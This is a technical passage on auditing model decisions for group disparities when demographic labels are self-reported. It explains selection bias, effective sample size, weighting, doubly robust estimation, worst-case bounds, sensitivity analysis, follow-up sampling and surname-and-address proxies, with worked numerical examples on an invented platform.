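All this assumes the organisation knows Y for every discloser. If it doesn't, R must mean that both A and Y are on record. A lender that sees only its own borrowers' repayments would then get the meaningless true positive rate of 100% that Valdrighi and colleagues describe.

Overcoming this problem requires further assumptions. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate how well a model will perform in a new population when past decisions determined whose outcomes are known. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest, and that every kind of person had some chance of having an outcome recorded. They note that the data cannot directly confirm the first assumption. A lender that rejects everyone below a set credit score violates the second. An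 auditor with voluntary labels would need both assumptions as well as the condition on disclosure.

### How much is a self-selected label worth?

The disclosure ratio gives the direction and size of the bias in one group's rate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error in a form that makes it easy to compare with sampling error. Among disclosers, the selection rate is the average of R × Ŷ over the whole group divided by the average of R, which is the disclosure rate f. Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of Ŷ, leaves

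error = covariance of R and Ŷ ÷ f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between disclosure and the decision within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the decision. The identity is exact and requires no assumption about why people disclose, provided that the recorded values are accurate.

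Suppose that 6% of group 2 disclose, which gives 12,000 labels, and that the correlation ρ is 0.01. The standard deviation of a decision that selects 20% of people is 0.4, so the error is 0.01 × 3.96 × 0.4, or 1.6 percentage points. A correlation this small arises if selected members disclose at about 6.5% and the others at 5.9%, a difference that few people running a survey would notice.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate. Here it is approximately

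f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²,

which comes to about 640. The 12,000 labels are worth no more than 640 random ones. If the correlation is 0.02, they are worth 160. The number of users does not appear in the formula, so a platform ten times as large with the same disclosure rate and correlation would have 120,000 labels from group 2, still worth about 640. In the example with the false gap, the correlation within group 2 is 0.048, and the group's 13,200 labels are worth about 30.

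An auditor cannot calculate ρ from the disclosers alone, because R is 1 for all of them. The log gives the correlation for the whole platform (0.01 in that example) but not the correlation within group 2, because the auditor does not know which non-disclosers belong to that group.

Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. He compared a large survey with the election result and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between saying one would vote for Donald Trump and being in the data. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

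Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave a clearer test, because their estimates could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three surveys of American adults. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and another, by the Census Bureau, reached about 75,000 per round by text message and email. By May 2021, these two surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The third, a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was much more accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

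In April 2021 the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10, although its organisers had weighted the answers by age and gender. The Census Bureau also weighted by race and education and was still wrong by more than ten points, so differences in these characteristics cannot explain all of the error. Some of it may come from people misreporting whether they were vaccinated rather than from who answered.

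Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. The accurate American panel stood out for the effort its organisers put into recruitment, which included lending tablets to people without internet access. A platform that relies on whoever clicks on an invitation is more like the Facebook survey than that panel.

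An audit compares groups, though, and the gap between two groups' rates can be more accurate than either rate if both are wrong in the same direction. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) extended Meng's identity to differences between groups and applied it to the Facebook survey. The median effective sample size was 7 for the overall vaccination rate and 1,999 for the difference between women and men. This is encouraging for auditors, but 1,999 is a tiny fraction of the answers collected, and the benefit depends on the two groups having similar biases.

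Changes over time are harder to judge. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's estimate of the weekly change in vaccination was typically wrong by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the level. Bradley and colleagues nevertheless found that the survey greatly overstated the rise in vaccination. Both can be true, because an error of 0.7 points in the same direction every week adds up to almost 10 points in 14 weeks. The error can also grow without any change in people's willingness to answer. As Bradley and colleagues point out, vaccination at first depended on who was eligible and later on who wanted it, so its link to answering surveys could strengthen. On a platform, a new version of the model could have the same effect by selecting the kind of people who tend to disclose their demographics.

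### When selection hides a real gap

Self-selection can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose the invented platform selects 20% of group 1 but only 15% of group 2, a ratio of 0.75, which is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Selected members of group 2 disclose at 8.5%, and everyone else, including all of group 1, discloses at 6%. Group 2's disclosers then include 2,550 selected people and 10,200 others, a selection rate of exactly 20%. This matches group 1's rate, so an auditor would see a narrow interval around a gap of zero. Nearly the same thing would happen if selected members of group 2 disclosed at 6% and rejected ones at 4.2%, perhaps because rejection made them trust the platform less.

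In the vaccination data, women were more likely than men to have had a first dose, by a median of 7 percentage points in the official figures and 5 in the Facebook survey. The survey showed the right direction but understated the gap. Goel and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they trained a model on census income data with missing rows, using a method designed to reduce differences between groups. The gap in selection rates was 7 points on the incomplete training data and 24 points on the test data, although some of the increase may come from the usual drop in performance on new data.

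Whether missing labels hide a gap can also depend on whether the auditor reports it as a difference or a ratio. *Modeling the Potential Impact of Missing Race and Ethnicity Data* examines American records of chlamydia and gonorrhoea diagnoses, some of which lacked the patient's race. The researchers assigned the diagnoses with no recorded race to racial groups in five different ways. Each time, the national differences between groups grew, while the ratios barely changed. This would be expected if each group had lost a similar share of its diagnoses, since removing a tenth of the cases from two groups also removes a tenth of the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. A ratio of selection rates isn't protected in this way when labels are voluntary, because non-disclosure removes people from both the selected count and the group total.

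Missing labels sometimes distort a measured gap only slightly. In the arthritis registry described in *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data*, Black patients had higher odds of active disease than White patients at their first follow-up visit. The odds ratios did not change significantly after staff filled in 94% of the missing entries for race. One centre had almost no labels because its computer system had failed to transfer them, a fault probably unrelated to how ill its patients were. However, the test was weak because half of the patients without a recorded race or ethnicity also lacked a disease score and so could not affect the result.

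## Can the distortion be corrected, or at least bounded?

The log records the model's decision and usage for every user, including those who don't disclose their demographics. This gives an auditor an advantage over a pollster, who doesn't know how non-respondents would vote. The auditor can measure how disclosure varies with the decision and with usage, then give more weight to labels from the kinds of user who rarely disclose.

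### Weighting the disclosers

A discloser's weight is the number of users that he or she stands for. If one in ten users of some kind disclose, each of those disclosers gets a weight of 10. The weighted selection rate of group a is

Σ Rᵢ wᵢ Ŷᵢ 1(Aᵢ = a) ÷ Σ Rᵢ wᵢ 1(Aᵢ = a),

where i runs over all users, wᵢ is the weight, and 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. In words, it is the total weight of the group's selected disclosers divided by the total weight of all its disclosers. For a true positive rate, both sums run only over people with Y = 1.

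There are several ways to find the weights. Post-stratification sorts all users into cells, for example by how often they sign in and whether the model selected them, and weights each cell by its number of users divided by its number of disclosers. With many columns, the cells hold too few disclosers. Ten columns with three levels each make 59,049 cells, nearly one for every discloser on the invented platform. Raking uses only the totals of each column. It scales the weights until the disclosers match all users on the first column, then on the second, which slightly disturbs the first match, and repeats the cycle until every column matches. Raking takes less data but assumes that each column multiplies the disclosure rate by its own factor, whatever the values of the others. Inverse-probability weighting fits a model that predicts disclosure from the whole record and sets the weight to 1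 ÷ π(X, Ŷ), where π is the disclosure probability.

Kennedy (2018), in *Efficient Nonparametric Causal Inference with Missing Exposure Information*, sets out the two assumptions an auditor needs when group labels are missing. Labels must be missing at random given the rest of the record, and every kind of user must have some chance of disclosing, because weighting cannot make up for kinds of user who never disclose. The auditor can partly check the second assumption by looking for kinds of user with no disclosers, but cannot test the first.

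Kennedy's version allows disclosure to depend on the outcome, which in an audit is the model's decision, Ŷ. A stricter version, in which disclosure depends only on usage, implies that selected and unselected users with the same usage disclose equally often. An auditor can check this in the log. If they don't disclose equally often, the disclosure model should include Ŷ.

### A case where weighting works

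Suppose instead that the platform's model is unfair, and that how often people sign in affects both selection and disclosure. The model selects 30% of frequent users and 10% of infrequent users. Frequent users disclose their group at a rate of 12% and infrequent users at 3%, regardless of their group or the model's decision. Half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 are frequent users.

| | Users | Disclosers | Selected disclosers | Weight |
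|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, frequent | 400,000 | 48,000 | 14,400 | 8.3 |
| Group 1, rare | 400,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 33.3 |
| Group 2, frequent | 20,000 | 2,400 | 720 | 8.3 |
| Group 2, rare | 180,000 | 5,400 | 540 | 33.3 |

The true selection rates are 20% for group 1 and 12% for group 2, a gap of 8 percentage points. Among people who disclosed their group, the rates are 26.0% and 16.2%, a gap of 9.8 points, because frequent users are overrepresented among them in both groups.

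The auditor knows that the platform has 420,000 frequent users, of whom 50,400 disclosed, and 580,000 rare users, of whom 17,400 disclosed, but not how the users divide between the groups. Dividing the number of users by the number who disclosed gives weights of 8.3 for frequent users and 33.3 for rare users. After weighting, group 2 has 24,000 people selected out of 200,000, or 12%, and group 1 has 160,000 out of 800,000, or 20%. The weighted gap is 8 points, equal to the true gap.

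The weighted counts add up to the right group sizes, even though the auditor did not use those sizes to calculate them. If a reliable outside figure for the size of group 2 exists, comparing it with the weighted count is an easy way to check the weights.

### Doubly robust estimation

Real usage records have many columns, and the auditor may get the disclosure model wrong. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts from the record how likely each user is to belong to group a. Call this prediction qᵢ. Each user then receives an estimated membership

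mᵢ = qᵢ + (Rᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (1(Aᵢ = a) − qᵢ),

and the group's selection rate is Σ Ŷᵢ mᵢ ÷ Σ mᵢ over all users. For a non-discloser, mᵢ is just the prediction. For a discloser, it is the prediction plus a weighted correction for how wrong that prediction turned out to be. The expression for mᵢ sits inside Kennedy's longer formula, which also adjusts for other differences between groups because its aim is to estimate causal effects.

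The estimate is right in large samples if either model is right. If the predictions are correct, the errors average out to zero even when the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, the weighted errors of the disclosers add up to the total error across all users, so the correction cancels it.

In the example of frequent and rare users, suppose an auditor predicts that every user has an 11.5% chance of belonging to group 2, because that is the group's share of the disclosers. The predictions alone give group 2 about 115,000 members and the platform's average selection rate of 18.4%. With the correct weights, the correction adds about 85,000 members but only 2,800 selected ones, which lowers the rate to 12%. Now suppose the auditor correctly predicts membership from sign-in frequency (4.8% for frequent users and 31% for rare ones) but wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to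 disclose. The estimate is again 12%. An auditor who makes both mistakes gets 9.7%.

There is some evidence that the extra model is worth adding. *Doubly Robust Treatment Effect Estimation with Missing Attributes* (Mayer, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for data with incomplete patient characteristics. No method was best in every simulation, but the doubly robust versions repeatedly did better than the plain ones. The paper also analysed 8,248 patients with brain injuries, some of whom had received tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding. The methods that were not doubly robust showed a significant increase in deaths from the drug. The doubly robust ones showed no clear effect, which is consistent with the evidence from randomised trials. The paper uses cross-fitting, in which each person's prediction comes from a model trained without that person's data. This lets an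 auditor use flexible machine-learning models without overfitting spoiling the result.

In *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference*, Wang, Stuart and Barnatchez (2026) simulated a case closer to the audit than that study, because the missing label was the group itself. They generated datasets of 2,000 people, hid the group of about 40% of them, and estimated the difference in outcomes between the groups after adjusting for other characteristics.

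| What disclosure depended on | Error using disclosers only | Error using the doubly robust correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little | Small |
| Other characteristics | −13% | Small |
| Other characteristics and the outcome | −21% | Small |
| All of these and the group itself | −36% | −22% |

The middle column also came from a doubly robust method, but one that used only the complete rows, so applying such a method to the disclosers alone doesn't solve the problem. The last row is the most worrying, because the correction removed well under half of the error when group membership itself affected disclosure. A doubly robust method protects against mistakes in its two models, but not if the assumption behind both of them is false.

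The simulations also show why the models should include the decision. In a further test where disclosure depended strongly on the outcome, Wang and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimate was 33% too small when both models ignored the outcome and 0.5% too small when they included it. Filling in missing groups with predictions that ignored the outcome made the estimated difference 46% too small even when disclosure was unrelated to the outcome, because the predictions assigned people to groups without regard to their outcomes.

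For error rates, the auditor may have to correct for missing values of both A and Y. Ulichney and Coston handle a similar problem by multiplying two weights, one for the difference between the old and new populations and one for the missing outcomes. On intensive-care records, their combined correction estimated the model's true performance more accurately than correcting for either problem alone. An auditor could likewise multiply a weight for disclosure by a weight for having a recorded outcome.

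### Rare disclosure and extreme weights

Weights become large when disclosure is rare. In the example, 17,400 rare users represent 580,000, so a few odd answers among them would each count 33 times. Standard theory assumes that disclosure probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. Gao and Gronsbell point out that this assumption fails when unlabelled records vastly outnumber labelled ones, as they do on most platforms.

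Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021), in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean*, extend doubly robust estimation to the case where the share of labelled records shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. They show that the method can still work if very small disclosure probabilities are uncommon enough. Their disclosure model starts from the low overall disclosure rate and estimates how each characteristic raises or lowers it. The million rows in the log add little accuracy, however, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of labels, and large weights reduce it further.

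A common remedy is to cap the weights. Wang and colleagues did this in their simulations by treating any disclosure probability below 2.5% as 2.5%, so no weight could exceed 40. The cap has little effect when 60% of people disclose but can have a large one when 6% do. Suppose rare users on the platform disclosed at a rate of 1% instead of 3%. Their weight should be 100, but the cap would cut it to 40.

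| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0 points |
| Disclosers, unweighted | 28.5% | 21.4% | 7.0 points |
| Disclosers, capped weights | 24.3% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |

The capped weights bring both rates closer to the truth but move the gap between them further from it. An auditor who caps weights should at least report the gap under several caps.

Another remedy is to exclude the kinds of users who rarely disclose their demographics. Zhang and colleagues note that this changes what the analysis estimates. The audit then covers only the kinds of users who disclose reasonably often, and the model may treat the excluded users worst.

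### A case where weighting fails

Weighting only slightly reduces the false gap of 7.3 points in the running example, which arises because selected members of group 2 disclose at 9% and everyone else at 6%. If the auditor weights by the decision, each selected discloser stands for 200,000 ÷ 13,200 = 15.2 users and each unselected discloser for 800,000 ÷ 48,000 = 16.7. This amounts to assuming that, in both groups, selected users disclose at 1.1 times the rate of unselected users, so the gap again falls only to 6.9 points.

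These weights correct too little for group 2 and are unnecessary for group 1. The right weight for a selected member of group 2 is 11.1, but the auditor can't calculate it without knowing how many selected members of group 2 did not disclose. A doubly robust estimate that uses the same record would fail for the same reason.

The only visible sign of the distortion is the weighted size of group 2, which is about 214,500 people instead of 200,000. An auditor who knows the true size could rake the disclosers to match both the group sizes and the decision totals, but this would remove the sign without correcting the error. Raking never changes the odds ratio between the groups, which is what self-selection distorted here. After raking, the rates are 18.6% and 25.5%, which is still a gap of 6.9 points.

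Better records might help. If the platform had logged which users came through the professional association that urged its members to complete their profiles, the auditor could have included that variable in the disclosure model and removed much of the false gap. This is a reason to record how each person came to the demographic question, but it also shows a general weakness of weighting, which depends on someone having thought of the right variable in advance.

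### Bounds that assume nothing about non-disclosers

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers assume data are "missing at random" far more often than they can justify. He thinks the assumption is rarely credible unless an experimenter chose at random whose data would be missing. He also states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility": conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He advises researchers to start with no assumptions and see what the data can establish.

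*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates the idea with a study of homeless people. The researchers want to know what share have a home six months later, but can find only some of them. The share is lowest if none of the people they can't find has a home, and highest if all of them do. Worst-case bounds like these are the narrowest range that the data alone can support.

In an audit the outcome is on record and the group is missing, so the auditor has to imagine the non-disclosers moving between groups. In the running example, 3,600 selected and 9,600 unselected people said that they belong to group 2. Another 186,800 selected and 752,000 unselected users said nothing, and each could belong to either group. Group 2's selection rate is lowest if it includes all of the unselected non-disclosers and none of the selected ones:

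3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 9,600 + 752,000) = 0.5%.

It is highest in the opposite case:

(3,600 + 186,800) ÷ (3,600 + 186,800 + 9,600) = 95.2%.

The same two extremes put the gap anywhere between 83 points in favour of group 1 and 94 points in favour of group 2.

Knowing the size of group 2 helps surprisingly little. If it has 200,000 members, at least 3,600 and at most 190,400 of them are selected, so the rate lies between 1.8% and 95.2%. These figures also follow from Manski's general formula:

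observed rate × disclosure rate ≤ true rate ≤ observed rate × disclosure rate + share that did not disclose.

Here the lower bound is 1.8%, which is the observed rate of 27.3% multiplied by the disclosure rate of 6.6%. Adding the 93.4% who did not disclose gives an upper bound of 95.2%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the same point for ratings on a scale, where the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of missing answers. Adding more users doesn't narrow the range unless a larger share of them disclose.

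The log does narrow the range for group 1. The formula alone would also allow this group a selection rate of up to 95.2%, but the model selected only 200,000 people, at least 3,600 of them from group 2, so group 1's rate cannot exceed 24.6%. Together, the log and the group sizes limit the gap to between 23 points in favour of group 1 and 94 points in favour of group 2.

Bounds like these can rarely show that a gap exists. Leaving aside what the log adds, suppose that both groups disclose at a rate f and that the disclosers show a gap of g. The smallest gap consistent with the data is f × g − (1 − f), so the bounds exclude zero only if

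g > (1 − f) ÷ f.

When 90% of people disclose their group, the measured gap must exceed 11 points for worst-case bounds to rule out a true gap of zero, and when 50% or fewer disclose, no measured gap is large enough. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. *Co-designing for Compliance* recommends them for voluntary data that may be missing not at random, but says they may be too wide to act on.

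That complaint is fair if the analysis ends with the bounds. They are useful as a first step because they show how much of a precise-looking answer comes from assumptions. An auditor who reports a gap of 7.3 points, plus or minus 0.8, using labels from 6% of users is relying on assumptions for nearly all of that answer.

Some reasons for missing data are easier to defend as random than others. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV in Malawi, where test results were missing for several reasons. Treating one of those reasons as random narrowed the bounds noticeably, and treating three as random narrowed them substantially. A platform can create a random reason itself by inviting only a random sample of users. If it invites 100,000 and persuades 60% to disclose, it gets the same 60,000 labels as if it invited a million and persuaded 6%. But the uninvited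 users' labels are then missing at random by design, so the bounds on a group's rate are about 40 points wide instead of 94. Surnames and addresses can also narrow the bounds because they make some group memberships more likely than others.

### How much self-selection would explain the gap?

An auditor who is willing to make some assumptions about self-selection, but not strong ones, can use a sensitivity analysis to find how strong self-selection would have to be to change the conclusion. The strength at which the conclusion changes is called the tipping point.

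A group's true odds of selection are its observed odds divided by its disclosure ratio. In the running example, the observed odds are 0.375 for group 2 and 0.25 for group 1, so the gap vanishes if group 2's ratio is 1.5 times group 1's. The ratios for groups 2 and 1 could be 1.5 and 1, or about 1.22 and 1 ÷ 1.22. The second pair looks more modest because neither group's behaviour has to be so unusual.

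The log rules out the second explanation. That explanation implies a selection rate of 23.4% in both groups, but the model selected 20% of all users. If the groups have equal rates, both rates must be 20%, and the ratios must then be 1.5 and 1. An auditor with only the disclosers' records would have to consider both explanations.

If the auditor also knows that group 2 has 200,000 members, only one number remains open, namely how many of them the model selected. Every possible answer implies a gap and a pair of disclosure ratios:

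| Group 2's true rate | Group 1's true rate | Gap in favour of group 2 | Group 2's disclosure ratio | Group 1's disclosure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3% | 18.2% | 9.1 points | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 25.5% | 18.6% | 6.9 points | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 22.5% | 19.4% | 3.1 points | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 15.0% | 21.3% | −6.3 points | 2.13 | 0.93 |

The auditor then has to judge which rows are believable. The second row is the assumption behind raking. The fourth row is the true one, but the auditor can't tell that from the data.

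Other patterns in the log can help an auditor judge how large a disclosure ratio is realistic. In the example with frequent and rare users, sign-in frequency alone produced a ratio of 1.4 in both groups, so 1.5 is plausible. A ratio that high in only one group is harder to explain. The association's campaign is one reason it could happen, but an auditor who hadn't heard of the campaign might well dismiss the fourth row.

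A mild assumption about the direction of self-selection can narrow the 117-point range of possible gaps. If selected people in each group are at least as likely to disclose as the others, both ratios are at least 1, and the gap must lie between zero and 9.1 points. This assumption fits a platform whose selected users sign in more often and so see more invitations to disclose, but not one where people disclose because the model has rejected them and they suspect discrimination.

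A finding of no gap deserves the same scrutiny. Suppose the disclosers in both groups have a selection rate of 20%, and that in group 1, selected and unselected people are equally likely to disclose. If selected people in group 2 are 1.31 times as likely to disclose as unselected people, that group's true selection rate is 16%, which is the four-fifths rule's warning threshold. If disclosure rates in the log differ by that much between other kinds of user, "no gap" is a weak conclusion.

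### Outside figures and follow-up

The auditor needs more information to narrow the range without more assumptions. The size of a group is the figure most likely to be available from outside sources, but in the running example it narrows the range for the gap at only one end. A count of group 2's members on the recruiters' list would be far more useful, since together with the group's size it would determine the gap. Few outside bodies would have such a count, though. Any benchmark also has to describe the platform's own users. A national census may put group 2 at 20% of adults, but the group could easily make up 10% or 30% of the people on a professional networking site.

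The more reliable method is to follow up with the people who didn't answer. In the 1940s the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following a cheap survey with an intensive effort to interview a random sample of those who had not responded. Because the sample is random, it represents all of the non-respondents, however much they differ from the people who answered the first time.

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 selected and 1,000 unselected non-disclosers at random, and every one of them answers. About 195 of the selected and 200 of the unselected will belong to group 2. Scaling these counts up to all non-disclosers and adding the original answers gives group 2 about 40,000 selected members out of 200,000, a rate of 20%. The false gap seen in the 61,200 voluntary answers disappears, with sampling error of about 3 points either way.

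Some people will refuse again. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, apply the worst case only to those who refuse twice. In one of their experiments, 536 of 1,980 participants skipped a second survey. The researchers picked 100 of the 536 at random and offered them four dollars instead of one, and 72 answered. On a scale from 0 to 6, the bounds on the effect under study ran from −1.54 to 1.71 before the follow-up and from −0.34 to 0.57 after it. The range narrowed by almost three quarters but still included zero.

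On the invented platform, the benefit depends on how many of the 2,000 people answer. The ranges below assume that the auditor knows the group sizes and that group 2 happens to make up the same share of those who answer as of those who refuse. They leave out sampling error.

| Share of the follow-up sample that answers | Possible gap in favour of group 2 |
|---|---|
| No follow-up | −23 to 94 points |
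| 70% | −7 to 28 points |
| 90% | −2 to 9 points |
| 100% | 0 |

A 70% response rate would be a remarkable success on a platform where 6% normally disclose, but it would still leave a wide range of possible values. The budget is therefore better spent on persuading a few hundred people than on sending reminders to hundreds of thousands.

The auditor can get a single figure from an incomplete follow-up by assuming that, among people with the same records, those who answer resemble those who refuse. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) work out the statistics for this approach in *Double sampling for informatively missing data*. They argue that the assumption is more plausible at the second stage than at the first, because the researchers control who enters the follow-up and how hard they try to reach each person. They also warn that it may fail if the follow-up is a telephone survey, because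 people can still decline. Reading existing medical charts avoids this problem because the patient doesn't have to cooperate. An audit of race or disability seldom has an equivalent source, and looking up the answer elsewhere would defeat the purpose of asking for consent.

Coppock and colleagues also require that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given at first. A person may report their ethnicity differently if the first round used an online form with a long list of options and the second uses an interviewer with a short one. The follow-up should therefore repeat the original question word for word.

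In the follow-up, the auditor can reasonably send another invitation to people who never opened the first. People who clicked "prefer not to say" have already answered, so it seems right not to ask them again. They then remain in the worst-case part of the calculation, and their number limits how far the range can narrow.

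## Can proxies extend the labels to people who did not disclose?

An auditor may still have the names and addresses of people who did not disclose their group. Where surnames and neighbourhoods differ by race, a proxy can use this information to estimate the probability that each user belongs to a given group. LinkedIn, for example, combines its members' survey answers with such a proxy.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

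The most common proxy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers introduced in 2008 to improve the race data in healthcare records. The CFPB later used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, give the formula as

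P(A = a ∣ surname, place) ∝ P(surname ∣ A = a) × P(A = a ∣ place).

For each group, the calculation multiplies the group's share of the residents in a person's neighbourhood by the share of the group's members who have that person's surname. The American census supplies both shares. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose that 3 in 1,000 members of group 2 have a certain surname, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of group 1. In a neighbourhood where 40% of residents belong to group 2 and the rest to group 1, a resident with that surname has a 67% chance of belonging to group 2, because (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67. Where only 10% belong to group 2, the chance is 25%. Real cases can be just as uncertain. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019)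 includes an illustration in which a person called Jones in one ZIP code has a 47% chance of being White and a 31% chance of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

The formula uses the same surname frequencies everywhere, so it assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. This assumption fails if, for example, "Asian" covers Korean and Indian families who live in different places. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out names held by fewer than 100 people. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that BISG is fairly accurate for the population as a whole, but much of this accuracy disappears once researchers account for socioeconomic factors. This is a concern for audits because many models' decisions depend on such factors.

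### Assigning people to groups or weighting them

An auditor can turn the probabilities into group rates in two ways. The thresholded estimator assigns each person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who reaches the cut-off for no group. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in every group:

weighted selection rate of group a = Σ pᵢ Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ,

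where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group a.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to explain why thresholding can exaggerate a gap. A rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. With a cut-off of 50%, the auditor assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group.

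| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of the advantaged and 80% of the disadvantaged in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Under the first policy, thresholding credits the approvals of 30 disadvantaged applicants to the advantaged group. Weighting gives the right answer because, within each neighbourhood, the lender treats both groups alike. Under the second policy it does not, and weighting is wrong too. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples

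weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = a), Ŷ ∣ Z)] ÷ P(A = a),

where Z is the proxy information. The covariance measures whether members of group a receive the decision more often than other people with the same surname and address. If they do, the weighted estimator understates their rate.

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race, using only the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the thresholding cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants dropped from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn that a low cut-off is not safer in general, because its smaller error here resulted from two larger errors that happened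 to offset each other.

Thresholding can also hide a gap. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) predicted race from surnames in data on criminal defendants in Florida. The proxy showed a disparity of 0.02 when the true one was above 0.10, and it ranked two types of model in the wrong order. Wrong assignments mix the groups, which shrinks the measured gap if the errors are unrelated to the decision. If the groups are equally large and the proxy misassigns 10% of each, the measured gap is 80% of the true one.

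A more accurate proxy can give a worse estimate of the gap between groups. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) trained seven classifiers to predict gender from census records and used each to estimate a gap in true positive rates whose actual size was 11.5 points. The least accurate classifier (82.7%) gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points, while one with an accuracy of 83.8% gave 20.5.

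### What a few labels add to a proxy

Suppose that the invented platform's users live in two districts, and that its model is unfair.

| | Group 1 users | Selected | Group 2 users | Selected | Selected, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80,000 | 20% | 120,000 | 15% | 17% |
| South | 720,000 | 25% | 80,000 | 20% | 24.5% |
| All | 800,000 | 24.5% | 200,000 | 17% | 23% |

The true gap is 7.5 points in favour of group 1. An auditor with only the log and the census can see the final column and knows that 60% of northern users and 10% of southern users belong to group 2. Weighting users by these shares gives selection rates of 23.75% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, a gap of 3.75 points, half the true gap. Assigning all northerners to group 2 and all southerners to group 1 gives exactly 7.5 points, but only because two errors cancel.

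A few labels can reveal the weighted estimator's bias. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that this bias depends on the proxy's average error among selected people and among unselected people. Here the proxy predicts that 40,000 selected users belong to group 2, but only 34,000 do. In a random sample of labels from selected users, about 14.8% would belong to group 2 instead of the predicted 17.4%, so the auditor could correct the count. For a true positive rate, the auditor needs the proxy's error only among people with a positive true outcome, measured separately for those the model selected and those it rejected. If no labels are available, Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible errors and reporting the range of results.

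This check is stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires that 60% of the people with a predicted probability of 60% belong to the group. The platform's proxy is calibrated in this sense in both districts and still gives the wrong gap. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that an auditor gets the right rates if the average prediction matches the group's true share separately among selected and unselected people. They therefore use the decision itself to predict race. They trained such a proxy on 70% of about 1.46 million mortgage applications and tested it on the rest. It estimated approval rates more accurately than the standard proxy for all four racial groups, with large improvements for Black and Hispanic applicants. However, they had about a million randomly selected labels for training.

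An auditor of a machine-learning model can also reduce the bias by building the proxy from the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting is unbiased if the proxy uses all the inputs that determine the decision, because people with identical inputs then get the same decision whatever their group. The organisation has those inputs, but the census does not report how they vary by group, so the auditor would have to learn this from the labels.

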